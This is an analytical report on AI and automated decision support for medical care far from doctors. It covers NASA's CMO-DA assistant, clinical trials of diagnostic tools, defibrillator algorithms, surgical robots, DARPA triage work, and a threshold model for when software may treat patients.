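NASA is working with Google to develop the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA), the prototype that guided the ultrasound demonstration at Johnson Space Center. It helps a crew medical officer or flight surgeon make decisions. It accepts text, speech and images from the crew, asks about symptoms, suggests diagnoses and recommends treatment.

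Ejenta describes the system as a set of specialised language models that work together as agents. NASA and Google adapted an open-source model using space medicine literature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The Jerusalem Post names the models as Llama 3 and Mistral-3 Small and reports that the training material covered 250 medical problems common in space. NASA owns the source code. AIwire (2025) reports that the system saves each recommendation with a timestamp so that a doctor can review it later.

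NASA tested the assistant with an objective structured clinical examination, a method medical schools use to assess students. Normally, a student examines an actor with a scripted illness while an examiner awards points against a checklist. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) presented the adapted test for NASA's Human Research Program. According to ITC.ua's *Medical care without a doctor*, three doctors, one of them an astronaut, scored the assistant's history-taking, reasoning, diagnosis and proposed treatment. The assistant scored 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain (pain in the side, between the ribs and hip).

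Although Google Cloud writes of "a wide range of medical scenarios", the published scores cover only these three. The 74% score is more likely an average of the examiners' marks, perhaps over several runs, than diagnostic accuracy, as news reports call it, since the diagnosis in a single scripted case is either right or wrong. If so, it would be a mistake to read the score as a 26% chance of a wrong diagnosis, or to use it as the software's accuracy in the rule for acting or waiting.

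None of the three complaints is among the eight sudden, life-threatening conditions that the doctors in Garcia-Gomez's survey agreed on. Flank pain, which has the most possible causes of the three and can be dangerous, had the lowest score. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern or to show that the assistant rarely misses an emergency. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one emergency in 20, NASA would need to test it on about 59 emergency cases with no misses, because a system that missed exactly one in 20 would have about a 5% chance of catching all 59 (0.95^59).

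In 2026 NASA's work has concentrated on connecting the assistant to other equipment and sources. A conference abstract from May, in which NASA also reports the link to the ultrasound probe, lists four further connections:

- a platform from Ejenta that collects data from medical devices and cabin sensors
- the instructions for ultrasound scans that astronauts have already followed on the space station
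- emergency procedures, with information for mission control about what the crew is doing
- UpToDate, a medical reference that doctors use widely, under an agreement with NASA.

Sensors and current references could reduce some failures in a consultation. A sensor can supply a temperature the caregiver forgot to take, and a current reference is a safer source for a dose than the model's memory. The abstract contains no new accuracy figures, so it is unknown whether the assistant's advice has improved.

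NASA is also testing an offline version, which a Mars crew would need. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the earlier prototype depended on remote computing, although AIwire described the assistant in 2025 as built to work with little or no connection. The new version uses RamaLama, open-source software backed by Red Hat, to run the models on a local computer. One kind of model handles medical reasoning in text, and another analyses images of symptoms. The test computer is a duplicate on the ground of one on the space station. RamaLama packages each model with the software it needs, so engineers can reproduce exactly what ran and check it later.

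The 2025 scores came from the assistant running in Google's cloud. If the offline version uses smaller or different models, NASA will have to repeat the examination before anyone can rely on those scores. The assistant is still a proof of concept. Ejenta states that nobody uses it for operational decisions and that NASA is not developing software for flights. Tarre says the next steps are more ground tests and a demonstration to NASA's leadership.

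### The person using the software

The doctors who scored CMO-DA knew which facts mattered, and users who don't may get worse results. In the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues, models did well alone but members of the public did badly with them. The experiment covered ten conditions, with scenarios such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in about 44% of cases, compared with more than 56% for the models alone, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The gap was much larger for naming the condition. People can decide to go to hospital without knowing what is wrong, so software for briefly trained caregivers should probably recommend an action before it lists possible diagnoses.

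Some of the loss comes from the models. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that they often mixed good and bad advice. Better software could ask for missing facts or give one clear instruction. Astronauts can also learn which facts to provide by practising with the software before launch, on colleagues who act out an illness.

The best evidence on trained caregivers comes from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool with OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the work of clinical officers. The officer still talks to the patient, examines them, types the notes and makes every decision. Whenever the officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software reviews it and shows a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer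 may open, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

This design avoids part of the Oxford problem, because the user doesn't have to know when to ask or what to ask about. An earlier version waited for the officer to press a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. The software still depends on what the officer can find. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer in Nairobi credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. She had to hear the abnormal sound through her own stethoscope, and a crew member with 40 hours of training might not recognise that sound.

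*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reviewers saw only the written records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so the officers may have learned from the warnings. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

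The later randomised trial found better notes and plans but no clear reduction in treatment failure. An expert review of 1,000 red alerts, reported by Agweyu and colleagues, helps to explain the gap. The experts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of alerts, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the officer's decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Much good advice therefore seems to have had little effect on treatment. A caregiver with no basis for rejecting advice would instead follow too much of it, including about one unsafe or inappropriate recommendation for every 24 red alerts. The solution to either problem depends partly on how planners divide the work.

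The results do not transfer easily to a place without contact. AI Consult runs through an online medical record, and the trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. Before Penda had a language model, it put simple decision trees into its records. Within a year, while other quality measures were also under way, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from about 40%, the national level, to over 90%. Decision trees cover fewer problems than a language model, but they run on almost any computer without a connection, so a remote clinic with neither decision trees nor a language model should probably start with decision trees.

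### Why agreement is not accuracy

In Kenya a clinical officer led every consultation. The Boston study is closer to a consultation by software alone, and its patients were real. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies beforehand, and patients had to speak English and own a computer. A doctor watched all 100 chats and never had to stop one, but in three cases stepped in to clarify or correct something. In one correction, AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as 3%.

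To check AMIE's list, three doctors who had not seen it read each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment and agreed on a final diagnosis. A laboratory test, scan or similar examination had confirmed the diagnosis for 46 of the 98 patients in the analysis. The other 52 diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgement, often because the patient got better without such a test. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this second group, where the evidence for the final diagnosis was weaker. The treating doctors had also received AMIE's list before the appointment, and most of those who returned a survey had apparently read it. If the list influenced their diagnoses, some of its agreement with the final diagnoses is not independent evidence that it was right.

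A study by Doctronic, an American company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, has a similar problem. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat et al., 2025) compares the company's own system with the clinicians who saw the same patients in 500 consecutive urgent-care video and phone consultations. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the system's in 36.1% of cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and rated the rest as equal.

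These figures measure how often the software agreed with clinicians, which limits its accuracy only loosely. Suppose the clinicians were right in 90% of cases (an invented figure) and each patient had one correct diagnosis. If all the clinicians' mistakes fell among the 19% of cases where the two differed, and the software was right each time the clinicians were wrong, its accuracy would be 91% (the 81% that matched plus 10%). If all the mistakes fell among the matching cases, the software would have made the same mistakes and also been wrong in every case where the two differed, so its accuracy would be 71% (81% minus 10%).

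Reviewing only the cases where the clinician and the software differ does not reveal mistakes they share. Such mistakes are likely, because both have only the patient's account and cannot press on the abdomen or listen to the chest. Agreement on treatment is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Many minor illnesses get the same advice, and if both recommend an unnecessary antibiotic, the study counts that as a success.

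Scripted cases avoid this difficulty because the writer decides what the patient has, but they leave out the confused and incomplete accounts that real patients give. Each result below therefore measures something different.

| Study | Cases | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 real patients | Final diagnosis in the record after eight weeks | First choice right in 56% |
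| Hayat and colleagues (Doctronic) | 500 real consultations | Same diagnosis as the clinician | First choice matched in 81% |
| *Doctorina MedBench* | 254 invented cases | Diagnosis set in advance | Right in 91% |
| Nelson and colleagues (CMO-DA) | 3 scripted complaints | Examiners' scores | 74% to 88% |

The lowest figure comes from the study that followed real patients for weeks. The patients and systems also differed between the studies, so this does not prove that the other figures are inflated, but a planner who has only an agreement rate should assume that true accuracy may be lower.

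The studies with real patients also tested older models. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 and AI Consult on GPT-4o, and newer models had replaced both by the time the results appeared in 2026. Newer models may well diagnose better, but so far most of the evidence for that comes from written cases and simulated conversations. A mission that must finalize its software before launch could choose an older model that has already been used with real patients under supervision, even though a newer one might score higher in tests.

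## Treating emergencies and choosing whom to treat first

Unlike a consultation, a cardiac arrest leaves almost no time for questions, and software has made one of the treatment decisions for decades. An automated external defibrillator (AED), found in many airports and gyms, determines whether a person who has collapsed should get an electric shock. It is not an AI agent, because it applies the same fixed test to the same kind of signal every time. But its use is probably the best-studied case of people with no medical qualification acting on a machine's life-or-death decision.

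### How a defibrillator decides

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers and pumps no blood. A strong electric shock can stop the quivering and allow a normal heartbeat to return. A shock does not restart a heart that has no electrical activity, and it can cause fibrillation in a heart that is beating normally, so a defibrillator has to identify the heart's rhythm before delivering one.

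When someone is unresponsive and not breathing normally, a bystander switches on the defibrillator and sticks two pads to the person's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal, and software examines a few seconds of it for features such as the height, speed and regularity of the waves. If the software detects fibrillation, or a dangerously fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, the device charges and a recorded voice warns everyone to stand clear. On most models the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, but a few models deliver it automatically. The bystander resumes chest compressions, and the device usually checks the rhythm again after two minutes.

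A bystander using an automated external defibrillator can withhold a shock that the device advises but cannot give one that it doesn't advise. The bystander also checks whether the person is conscious, which the device cannot tell from the heart's electrical activity, since some people with a very fast rhythm are still awake. The requirement that the person be "unresponsive and not breathing normally" therefore works like the condition in a standing order.

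The American Heart Association's goals for automated defibrillators are stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones. A device should recognise more than 90% of clear fibrillation, but withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that a shock would not help. This makes sense because a shock could kill someone who has only fainted, whereas a patient whose fibrillation the device misses still gets chest compressions and another check two minutes later.

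Devices in real use have met these goals or come close. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reviews 3,448 rhythm checks in Boston between 1995 and 1997. Only two errors led to an unnecessary shock, but in 130 checks a patient who needed a shock did not get one, so the overall detection rate was 81%. Operators caused 70 of those misses and the device caused 55. Without the operators' errors, the rate would have been about 91%.

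Chest compressions also disturb the signal. One commercial algorithm detected only 72% of fibrillation in recordings distorted by compressions, according to *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*. Most devices therefore prompt the bystander to pause. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, tested a newer device that also analyses the rhythm during compressions. It prompts an early pause only to confirm that a shock is needed; otherwise, the pause comes after the usual two minutes. Among 285 patients of the Paris fire brigade, it recognised 94.9% of fibrillation and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 other checks. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. Every patient had already had a rhythm that needed a shock, so the results may not hold for everyone who collapses.

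### The public-access trial

*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators, 2004) tested whether giving defibrillators to lay volunteers saves lives. The trial involved more than 19,000 volunteers at 993 places in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, and randomly assigned each place to one of two emergency plans. At half the places, volunteers learned to recognise a cardiac arrest, call an ambulance and give chest compressions and rescue breaths. At the other half, they also learned to use defibrillators, which had to be within three minutes' reach.

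Thirty people survived to leave hospital after 128 cardiac arrests in the places with defibrillators, compared with 15 after 107 arrests in the others. The investigators compared the number of survivors per place rather than survival rates, because volunteers with a defibrillator might have been more likely to report an arrest. The number of survivors per place was twice as high with defibrillators (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77), so the true benefit could be small or very large. No device gave an unnecessary shock. The recorded harms were mainly temporary distress among volunteers and the theft of some defibrillators.

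Speed probably explains much of the benefit. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, describes a study of Las Vegas casinos in which 74% of people survived if they got a shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, and 49% survived if it came later. But someone has to fetch the defibrillator, and in England bystanders use one in fewer than 5% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, according to *Identifying and overcoming barriers to automated external defibrillator use*. In the trial, only two of the survivors collapsed in residential buildings.

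The defibrillator suits delegation unusually well. It only has to determine whether to give a shock, and it measures the abnormality directly, since fibrillation is an electrical pattern. A blood test or an X-ray usually gives only indirect evidence of disease. Harm comes too quickly to wait for a doctor, and a patient in fibrillation will almost certainly die without a shock, so the shock adds little risk. Few other emergencies have all of these features. Treatment is just as urgent in a severe allergic reaction, but no single measurement shows whether the patient needs it.

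Even a correct shock may not be enough to save a patient far from a hospital. The survivors in the trial went to hospitals, where doctors could treat a blocked artery or support a weakened heart. A crew on the way to Mars might restart a heart but have no way to treat the cause.

### NASA's chest-injury scenario

Treating a blow to the chest requires several decisions, and the right ones change with the patient's condition. Russell and colleagues use their invented case of a crew member hurt by exercise equipment to show how software, the crew and people on Earth might share these decisions. The crew comes to suspect a collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall.

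| Stage | What the software decides | What the crew does | What Earth knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blow | Estimates a low risk of heart disease from the patient's record and asks for vital signs and a heart tracing | The patient reports pain on the left side. The medical officer photographs the bruise and attaches the leads | Nothing until the first alert arrives |
| First diagnosis | Ranks a bruise as most likely, recommends a blood test for heart damage, the painkiller naproxen and a cold pack | The officer draws blood and treats the pain | The surgeon and a cardiologist agree with the plan after the crew has started it |
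| Thirty minutes later | Detects lower blood oxygen and a faster heartbeat, and recommends oxygen and a lung scan | The patient reports shortness of breath. The officer gives oxygen and scans the chest | Still has only the earlier data |
| Suspected collapsed lung | Finds that the left lung no longer slides against the chest wall, and tells the officer to wait for advice | The officer watches the patient and studies how to insert a needle or drain | A trauma team reviews the scan and recommends pure oxygen and repeated scans for 48 hours |
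| Two days later | Closes the case | The patient has improved | The surgeon allows limited duty |

The scenario doesn't specify the delay, so suppose a signal takes 22 minutes each way and the surgeon needs five minutes for each review. If the officer sends the heart tracing ten minutes after the blow, the surgeon's agreement that this is a bruise arrives at minute 59. If the patient becomes short of breath at minute 45, this reassurance arrives after the crew has abandoned the diagnosis. Advice on a scan sent at minute 50 arrives at minute 99. Every message from Earth should therefore identify the latest data its author had seen, or a worried crew may mistake old advice for new.

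The instruction to wait is the riskiest part of the plan. An air leak can act as a one-way valve, so each breath traps more air in the chest until the pressure stops blood from returning to the heart. This can kill within minutes, and the treatment is to let the air out through a needle. In the scenario, the patient improves with oxygen, which makes waiting reasonable. If the patient's blood pressure had dropped instead, the officer would have had to insert the needle after a short lesson, under emergency authority granted beforehand.

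Two earlier recommendations are also debatable. The software advises against repeating the blood test, to save supplies, but the test measures a protein that can take hours to rise after heart damage, so one normal result soon after the blow is weak reassurance. The software also recommends naproxen, which makes blood clot less easily, before anyone has looked for bleeding in the chest. Both choices suit a bruise but are less suitable if that diagnosis is wrong. A cautious system would look for treatment that is also acceptable under the second most likely diagnosis.

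Russell and colleagues also describe how the case might go without software. The officer searches for a protocol, reads the patient's record and sends Earth an incomplete report. The reply takes between 45 minutes and several hours, while the patient struggles to breathe, and may only ask for more tests. The officer also has to reconcile the advice with whatever protocol the crew is following. The comparison is plausible, but the same people wrote both versions, so it can only illustrate how the system is supposed to help.

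### Letting software adjust fluids, drugs and oxygen

The 48 hours of oxygen would use a lot of a spacecraft's supply. An ordinary mask at 10 litres a minute would use 28,800 litres, or about 38 kg, as much as one astronaut consumes in more than six weeks. Much of it would escape into the cabin and increase the risk of fire. A closed-loop system can reduce the waste by reading the patient's blood oxygen from a finger sensor and giving only enough oxygen to reach a target level.

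An oxygen controller's target has to match the purpose of the treatment. Doctors give pure oxygen for a collapsed lung partly because it helps the body absorb the trapped air, even when the patient's blood oxygen is already normal. A controller set only to keep blood oxygen normal would turn the flow down and remove that benefit.

Blood pressure controllers work similarly, by changing the flow of a drug such as noradrenaline, which tightens the blood vessels. Fluids are harder to control because they act more slowly and are difficult to remove. Some systems give a small amount, often about 100 ml, and check whether the heart pumps more blood with each beat. If it doesn't, more fluid may only collect in the lungs.

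In the experiments closest to field conditions, a University of Pittsburgh team led by Michael Pinsky injured the livers of 12 anaesthetised pigs, let their blood pressure fall to a dangerous level, and then had software control both fluids and a blood pressure drug. All 12 stayed stable for about three hours, including four that the team moved by road or air during treatment. However, the pigs already had the necessary catheters in place when the software took over, and three hours is short compared with a long evacuation.

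The human trials took place in hospitals. Joosten and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 38 patients having major surgery to manual care or to a system that adjusted noradrenaline by itself and advised the anaesthetist on fluids. Blood pressure was too low for 1.2% of the operating time with the system and 21.5% without it. L'Her and colleagues (2017) compared automatic and manual control of oxygen in 187 emergency patients with breathing problems. Blood oxygen stayed in the target range 81% of the time under automatic control and 51% under manual control.

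These trials show that software can hold blood pressure steadier than busy staff can, but they were too small to show whether it saves lives. They also provide little evidence about treating a bleeding casualty far from a surgeon, because noradrenaline can keep blood pressure normal while the patient goes on losing blood. Large amounts of clear fluid dilute the substances that make blood clot, and a higher pressure can reopen a wound. A controller that reports only blood pressure could therefore hide continued bleeding. It should also show how much drug and fluid it needs to hold the target, since a rising requirement is a warning sign.

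Setting up the equipment is another obstacle. Blood pressure control works best with a catheter in an artery, which a crew member with 40 hours of medical training would have trouble placing. Oxygen control needs only a finger sensor and a mask, so it is the easiest of these treatments to use within preset dose limits in a remote clinic or on a small ship.

### Robots that operate

Stopping the bleeding may require surgery, and surgical robots in ordinary clinical use cannot operate alone. *Robot-assisted surgery in space* (Pantalone, Faini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a surgeon at a console plans the operation and controls the instruments, while the robot only carries out the movements. Surgeons perform worse once the signal delay exceeds about 0.3 seconds. Displays that predict the robot's movements can extend this limit to about 2 seconds, but a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to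 travel to the Moon and back, even at the speed of light. In 2024, surgeons in Nebraska used a small robot on the space station to cut rubber bands, with a delay of less than a second. If the patient were on Mars, a surgeon on Earth would see a cut artery many minutes after it had started to bleed.

Autonomous robots avoid the delay. In 2025, Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported on SRT-H, a system that learned one part of gallbladder removal from recordings of people operating on pig organs. One program uses camera images to generate the next step in words, such as clipping a duct, and another converts that instruction and the images into movements. If a grip slips, the first program can generate a correction. The researchers divided the procedure into 17 tasks, which involved finding, clipping and cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery. The robot succeeded on all eight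 gallbladders it had not seen before, without human help but more slowly than a surgeon.

Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive, but it is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The organs came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot also did not separate the gallbladder from the liver, which is a large part of the real operation.

Experiments in living animals have covered narrower work. *Surgery in the Next Space Missions* (Pantalone, 2023) describes how, in 2022, a robot called STAR joined two ends of a living pig's intestine in a highly controlled setting. A person chose among the robot's plans for placing the stitches. In 2025, a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that a robot had learned short tasks in simulation, such as picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel, and then done them in live pigs.

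Besides accurate cutting and stitching, an operation in the field would require someone to make the diagnosis, put the patient to sleep, keep the area sterile, insert the instruments and replace lost blood. Emergencies also involve swollen or torn tissue that looks unlike the robot's training examples, and if the robot fails halfway, a surgeon must take over. Pantalone notes that patients with severe injuries may need open surgery, which requires an experienced surgeon. In weightlessness, astronauts must also tie down the patient and every instrument. This made surgery on rats aboard a space shuttle in 1998 take 1.5 to 2 times as long.

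Pantalone cites a 2019 estimate that a fully capable robot might not exist until the end of this century. That may be too pessimistic about the robot's skill, given how much happened between 2022 and 2025. But a ship or polar station would also need an anaesthetist's skills and a blood supply, which progress in robotics doesn't provide. For a crew today, treating appendicitis with antibiotics is a much more realistic plan than sending a robot to operate.

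### Finding and sorting many casualties

When several people are hurt, treating one makes another wait. If the aim is to save the most lives, the medic should start with the person whose chance of survival rises most from being treated now. This is not always the person with the worst injury, because some patients will die whatever the medic does and others can safely wait. The medic therefore needs to know where the casualties are, how badly they are hurt and how quickly each is getting worse.

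The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a three-year competition called the DARPA Triage Challenge. Teams sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters to find and assess casualties. The final took place in Texas in November 2026. According to DARPA, half of the final score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located casualties and judged their condition, 30% on evacuation decisions, and 20% on the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time.

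Team RoboScout from the University of Maryland won the $1.5 million first prize with drones and three robot dogs. The drones map open ground while the dogs search buildings and vehicles. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains how a dog measures vital signs without touching the patient. Software calculates the pulse from tiny changes in the colour of the face, recorded by a camera, and a 3D camera tracks the chest as the person breathes. Other software combines these readings with statistics from real injuries to rank casualties for evacuation. Herschbach's *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (2026) reports that the results appear as coloured pins on the medics' tablets and that the medics decide whom to treat.

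One scenario simulated a tornado at an outdoor market, with 54 casualties. Two medics had 25 minutes, less than a minute of a medic's time per casualty. RoboScout and its medics found everyone the organisers had placed in the scenarios, whereas medics without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. This last result may be the most useful to an isolated crew, which would rarely have to search for its casualties but could easily miss that a quiet one is getting worse.

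Team members controlled the robots by hand for almost 40% of each run. The casualties were manikins or volunteers with make-up and warmed artificial blood. Jeremy Pamplin, DARPA's programme manager, said that the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients. Performance also depended heavily on the setting. DARPA reports that DART, the winning team at the 2025 event, scored 536 points in one scenario and 192 in the other.

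A separate part of the challenge used hospital records instead of robots. Teams trained software on more than 6,000 trauma cases to predict which patients would need a life-saving treatment. For the final, DARPA set three tasks: predicting these needs from the first five minutes of care, updating the prediction for the next 20 minutes as data arrived, and adjusting the recommendations to the supplies available. The last task is closest to the choice a clinic faces when it has two bags of blood and three bleeding patients. However, doctors don't always give patients the treatment they need, so software trained on records of what doctors did may also learn their mistakes.

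Some teams want people to keep the final decision. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system tested at the challenge and proposes that it remain a tool for expert responders. Leaving the decision to people is easier at a disaster site with medics than on a small ship where the only trained officer is among the injured.

### Matching a decision-maker's values

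Even with perfect information, experts may disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme, launched in 2022, studies whether software can make these choices the way a particular person would. The programme focuses on "difficult decisions where experts often disagree", not on medical competence, according to DARPA (2025).

A medic first answers triage problems that have more than one defensible solution, and researchers use the answers to score the medic on traits such as willingness to take risks. They then instruct a language model to decide as someone with those scores would. Finally, they calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the model's choices match the medic's. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents this score as a way to establish appropriate trust in the model.

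*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides test problems for traits that can affect whom a decision-maker treats first, including fairness, attachment to protocol, and "moral desert", the belief that people who caused the harm deserve less. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, the thief more seriously. With no special instruction, the model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When the researchers set moral desert to high, the model treats the other person first.

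Planners can estimate how many additional deaths such a setting would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the thief has an 80% chance of survival if treated first and 40% if treated second, while the defender has 98% and 90%. Treating the thief first saves 1.70 lives on average (0.80 + 0.90), and treating the defender first saves 1.38 (0.98 + 0.40). The moral preference for the defender therefore leads to an average of 0.32 more deaths each time this situation occurs. Software could show that figure during planning to whoever chooses the setting.

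The largest reported test, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, has results from 64 military medical staff, recruited from groups made up mostly of combat medics. The researchers measured how much each person favours patients who were not to blame, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current one. Participants then saw decisions by software that matched their scores and by software that did not, and rated how much they trusted each.

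When participants had to choose, they preferred to delegate to the matched software over the unadjusted version in 85% of cases. The link between alignment and trust was weaker. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only around 5% of the variation in trust ratings, and people evidently trust or distrust a decision-maker for many other reasons. I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* describes an earlier plan to mix in decisions by a human professional without telling the judges. McVay and colleagues do not report that comparison, so their results don't show whether medics would trust the software as much as a colleague.

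DARPA originally planned to move from small military units to mass-casualty events in the second phase, according to its *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023). *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes the second phase as an extension to cybersecurity. The method may suit both fields, but success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that it works for triage.

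### Does a match make the choice right?

Software that copies a person's values also copies that person's faults. A medic who favours comrades will prefer, and probably trust more, a system that does the same. Yet the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which armed forces treat the wounded. Two of the four traits in the military test, blame and membership of one's own unit, are not medical reasons. A high alignment score on either could mean that the software consistently violates this rule.

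People's answers to test problems also may not match the values they would endorse on reflection. A medic may stay with a friend in a virtual emergency and still believe that the stranger should have come first. Software that learns from this behaviour would repeat the medic's lapse with every casualty.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the software must contain someone's priorities before it is used. Always treating the most severe injury first is also a moral choice, since the system may spend an hour on one patient while two others die. If nobody sets the priorities openly, they come from the training data or from whoever wrote the instructions, and the people on site may discover them only when the system chooses between two of their colleagues. If the priorities are an explicit numerical setting, people can at least debate, test and change them before departure.

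Planners do have to fix the priorities in advance, as the reply argues, but it doesn't follow that they should copy them from an individual medic. A health service or an armed force can set a common rule within the law, then use the DARPA method to check whether the software follows it. Individual values would matter only where the rule leaves a choice, such as between two patients whose needs are equally urgent and who are equally likely to benefit. Drawing lots is also an option in such cases, and survivors may find it easier to accept.

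Spacecraft crews face triage decisions that hospitals rarely do. Garcia-Gomez proposes that onboard software should consider the mission's fundamental priorities when it recommends emergency treatment. If a geologist and the only pilot who can land the spacecraft are both bleeding, treating the pilot first might save the whole crew, even if the geologist is in greater danger. This reason for favoring the pilot disappears if someone else can land the spacecraft or it can land itself. Pantalone raises the even harder choice of whether to stop treating one injured crew member to keep enough supplies for the others. Crew members can discuss both cases before launch, when none of them knows who will be the patient.

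## Setting limits on when the system may act

Crews can also agree before launch on when the software may treat a patient without asking anyone. A fixed series of questions works better than a vague limit such as "only in an emergency", because the surgeon can approve the questions in advance and the crew can practise them. A vague limit is little help to a frightened caregiver, and software can't apply it consistently.

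### Five questions in order

The order matters because a confidence score means little if a sensor is faulty or the patient is unlike anyone in the software's training data.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data adequate? | Go on | Test further: repeat the measurement or ask for what is missing |
| Is the case within the system's scope? | Go on | Abstain from a diagnosis and escalate |
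| Is confidence above the threshold for this treatment? | Go on | Test further if a result could change the decision. Otherwise watch the patient |
| Can a clinician answer within the time to harm? | Escalate, and take a temporary measure if waiting is risky | Go on |
| Do the limits permit an action that would help? | Act, starting with the action that is easiest to reverse | Abstain and give the caregiver the printed protocol |

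Suppose a crew member near Mars has a fever, a racing pulse and slight confusion, and the software flags possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The blood pressure reading looks implausible, so the software prompts the crew to repeat it. Sepsis is on the list of permitted conditions, and its estimated probability of 40% is well above the threshold for antibiotics. If the surgeon's reply will take 50 minutes and the crew's guide allows an hour before the first dose, the software sends the case to Earth, and the crew sets up a drip and prepares the antibiotic while they wait. If the Sun is blocking the link, the crew gives the first dose at once on the software's instruction. Surgery to drain the infection is not on the list, so the software makes no decision about it.

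Some patients get worse too quickly for the first three questions to be answered. The procedure should then go straight to the last two, but permit only temporary measures such as oxygen. Otherwise a broken sensor could leave a patient in shock with no help.

The fourth question depends on an estimate of how long the patient can wait. In the system that Garcia-Gomez proposes for Mars, the software makes this estimate itself, and its emergency protocols use the estimate to determine whether to wait for mission control or proceed. If the estimate is too short, the software can proceed when it should have waited. Planners can prevent this by setting a time to harm for each condition in advance and requiring the caregiver to confirm any shorter estimate.

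Scope is also hard to define in space because the patients change, so a crew member who was within scope at launch may be outside it by the time the spacecraft reaches Mars. Garcia-Gomez distinguishes two kinds of change. Some conditions, such as kidney stones, become more common than on Earth, and engineers can partly correct for this by adjusting the software's starting probabilities. A disease may also produce different signs in a body that has spent a year in weightlessness, which engineers can't correct for without data from such patients.

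### The treatment threshold

Doctors rarely wait until they are certain before treating a patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this intuition into a formula in 1975.

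*The threshold model revisited* gives the equations behind it. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, and give each of the four possible outcomes a value:

- U₁ if the patient is ill and gets the treatment
- U₂ if the patient is not ill and gets the treatment
- U₃ if the patient is ill and does not get it
- U₄ if the patient is not ill and does not get it.

The expected value of treating is pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and the expected value of not treating is pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Treating is better when

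p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂).

The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of needed treatment, B, and U₄ − U₂ is the harm of unnecessary treatment, H. The two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = H/(H + B).

Suppose an antibiotic lowers the risk of death by 30 percentage points in a patient who has the infection, and does harm equivalent to 2 points in a patient who does not. The threshold is 2/(2 + 30), so the crew should treat when the probability of infection is above about 6%. These values are invented.

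| Treatment | H | B | Treat above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a suspected severe infection | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| The same antibiotic when it is the last course on board | 6 | 26 | 19% |
| Operation by a crew with little training | 20 | 10 | 67% |

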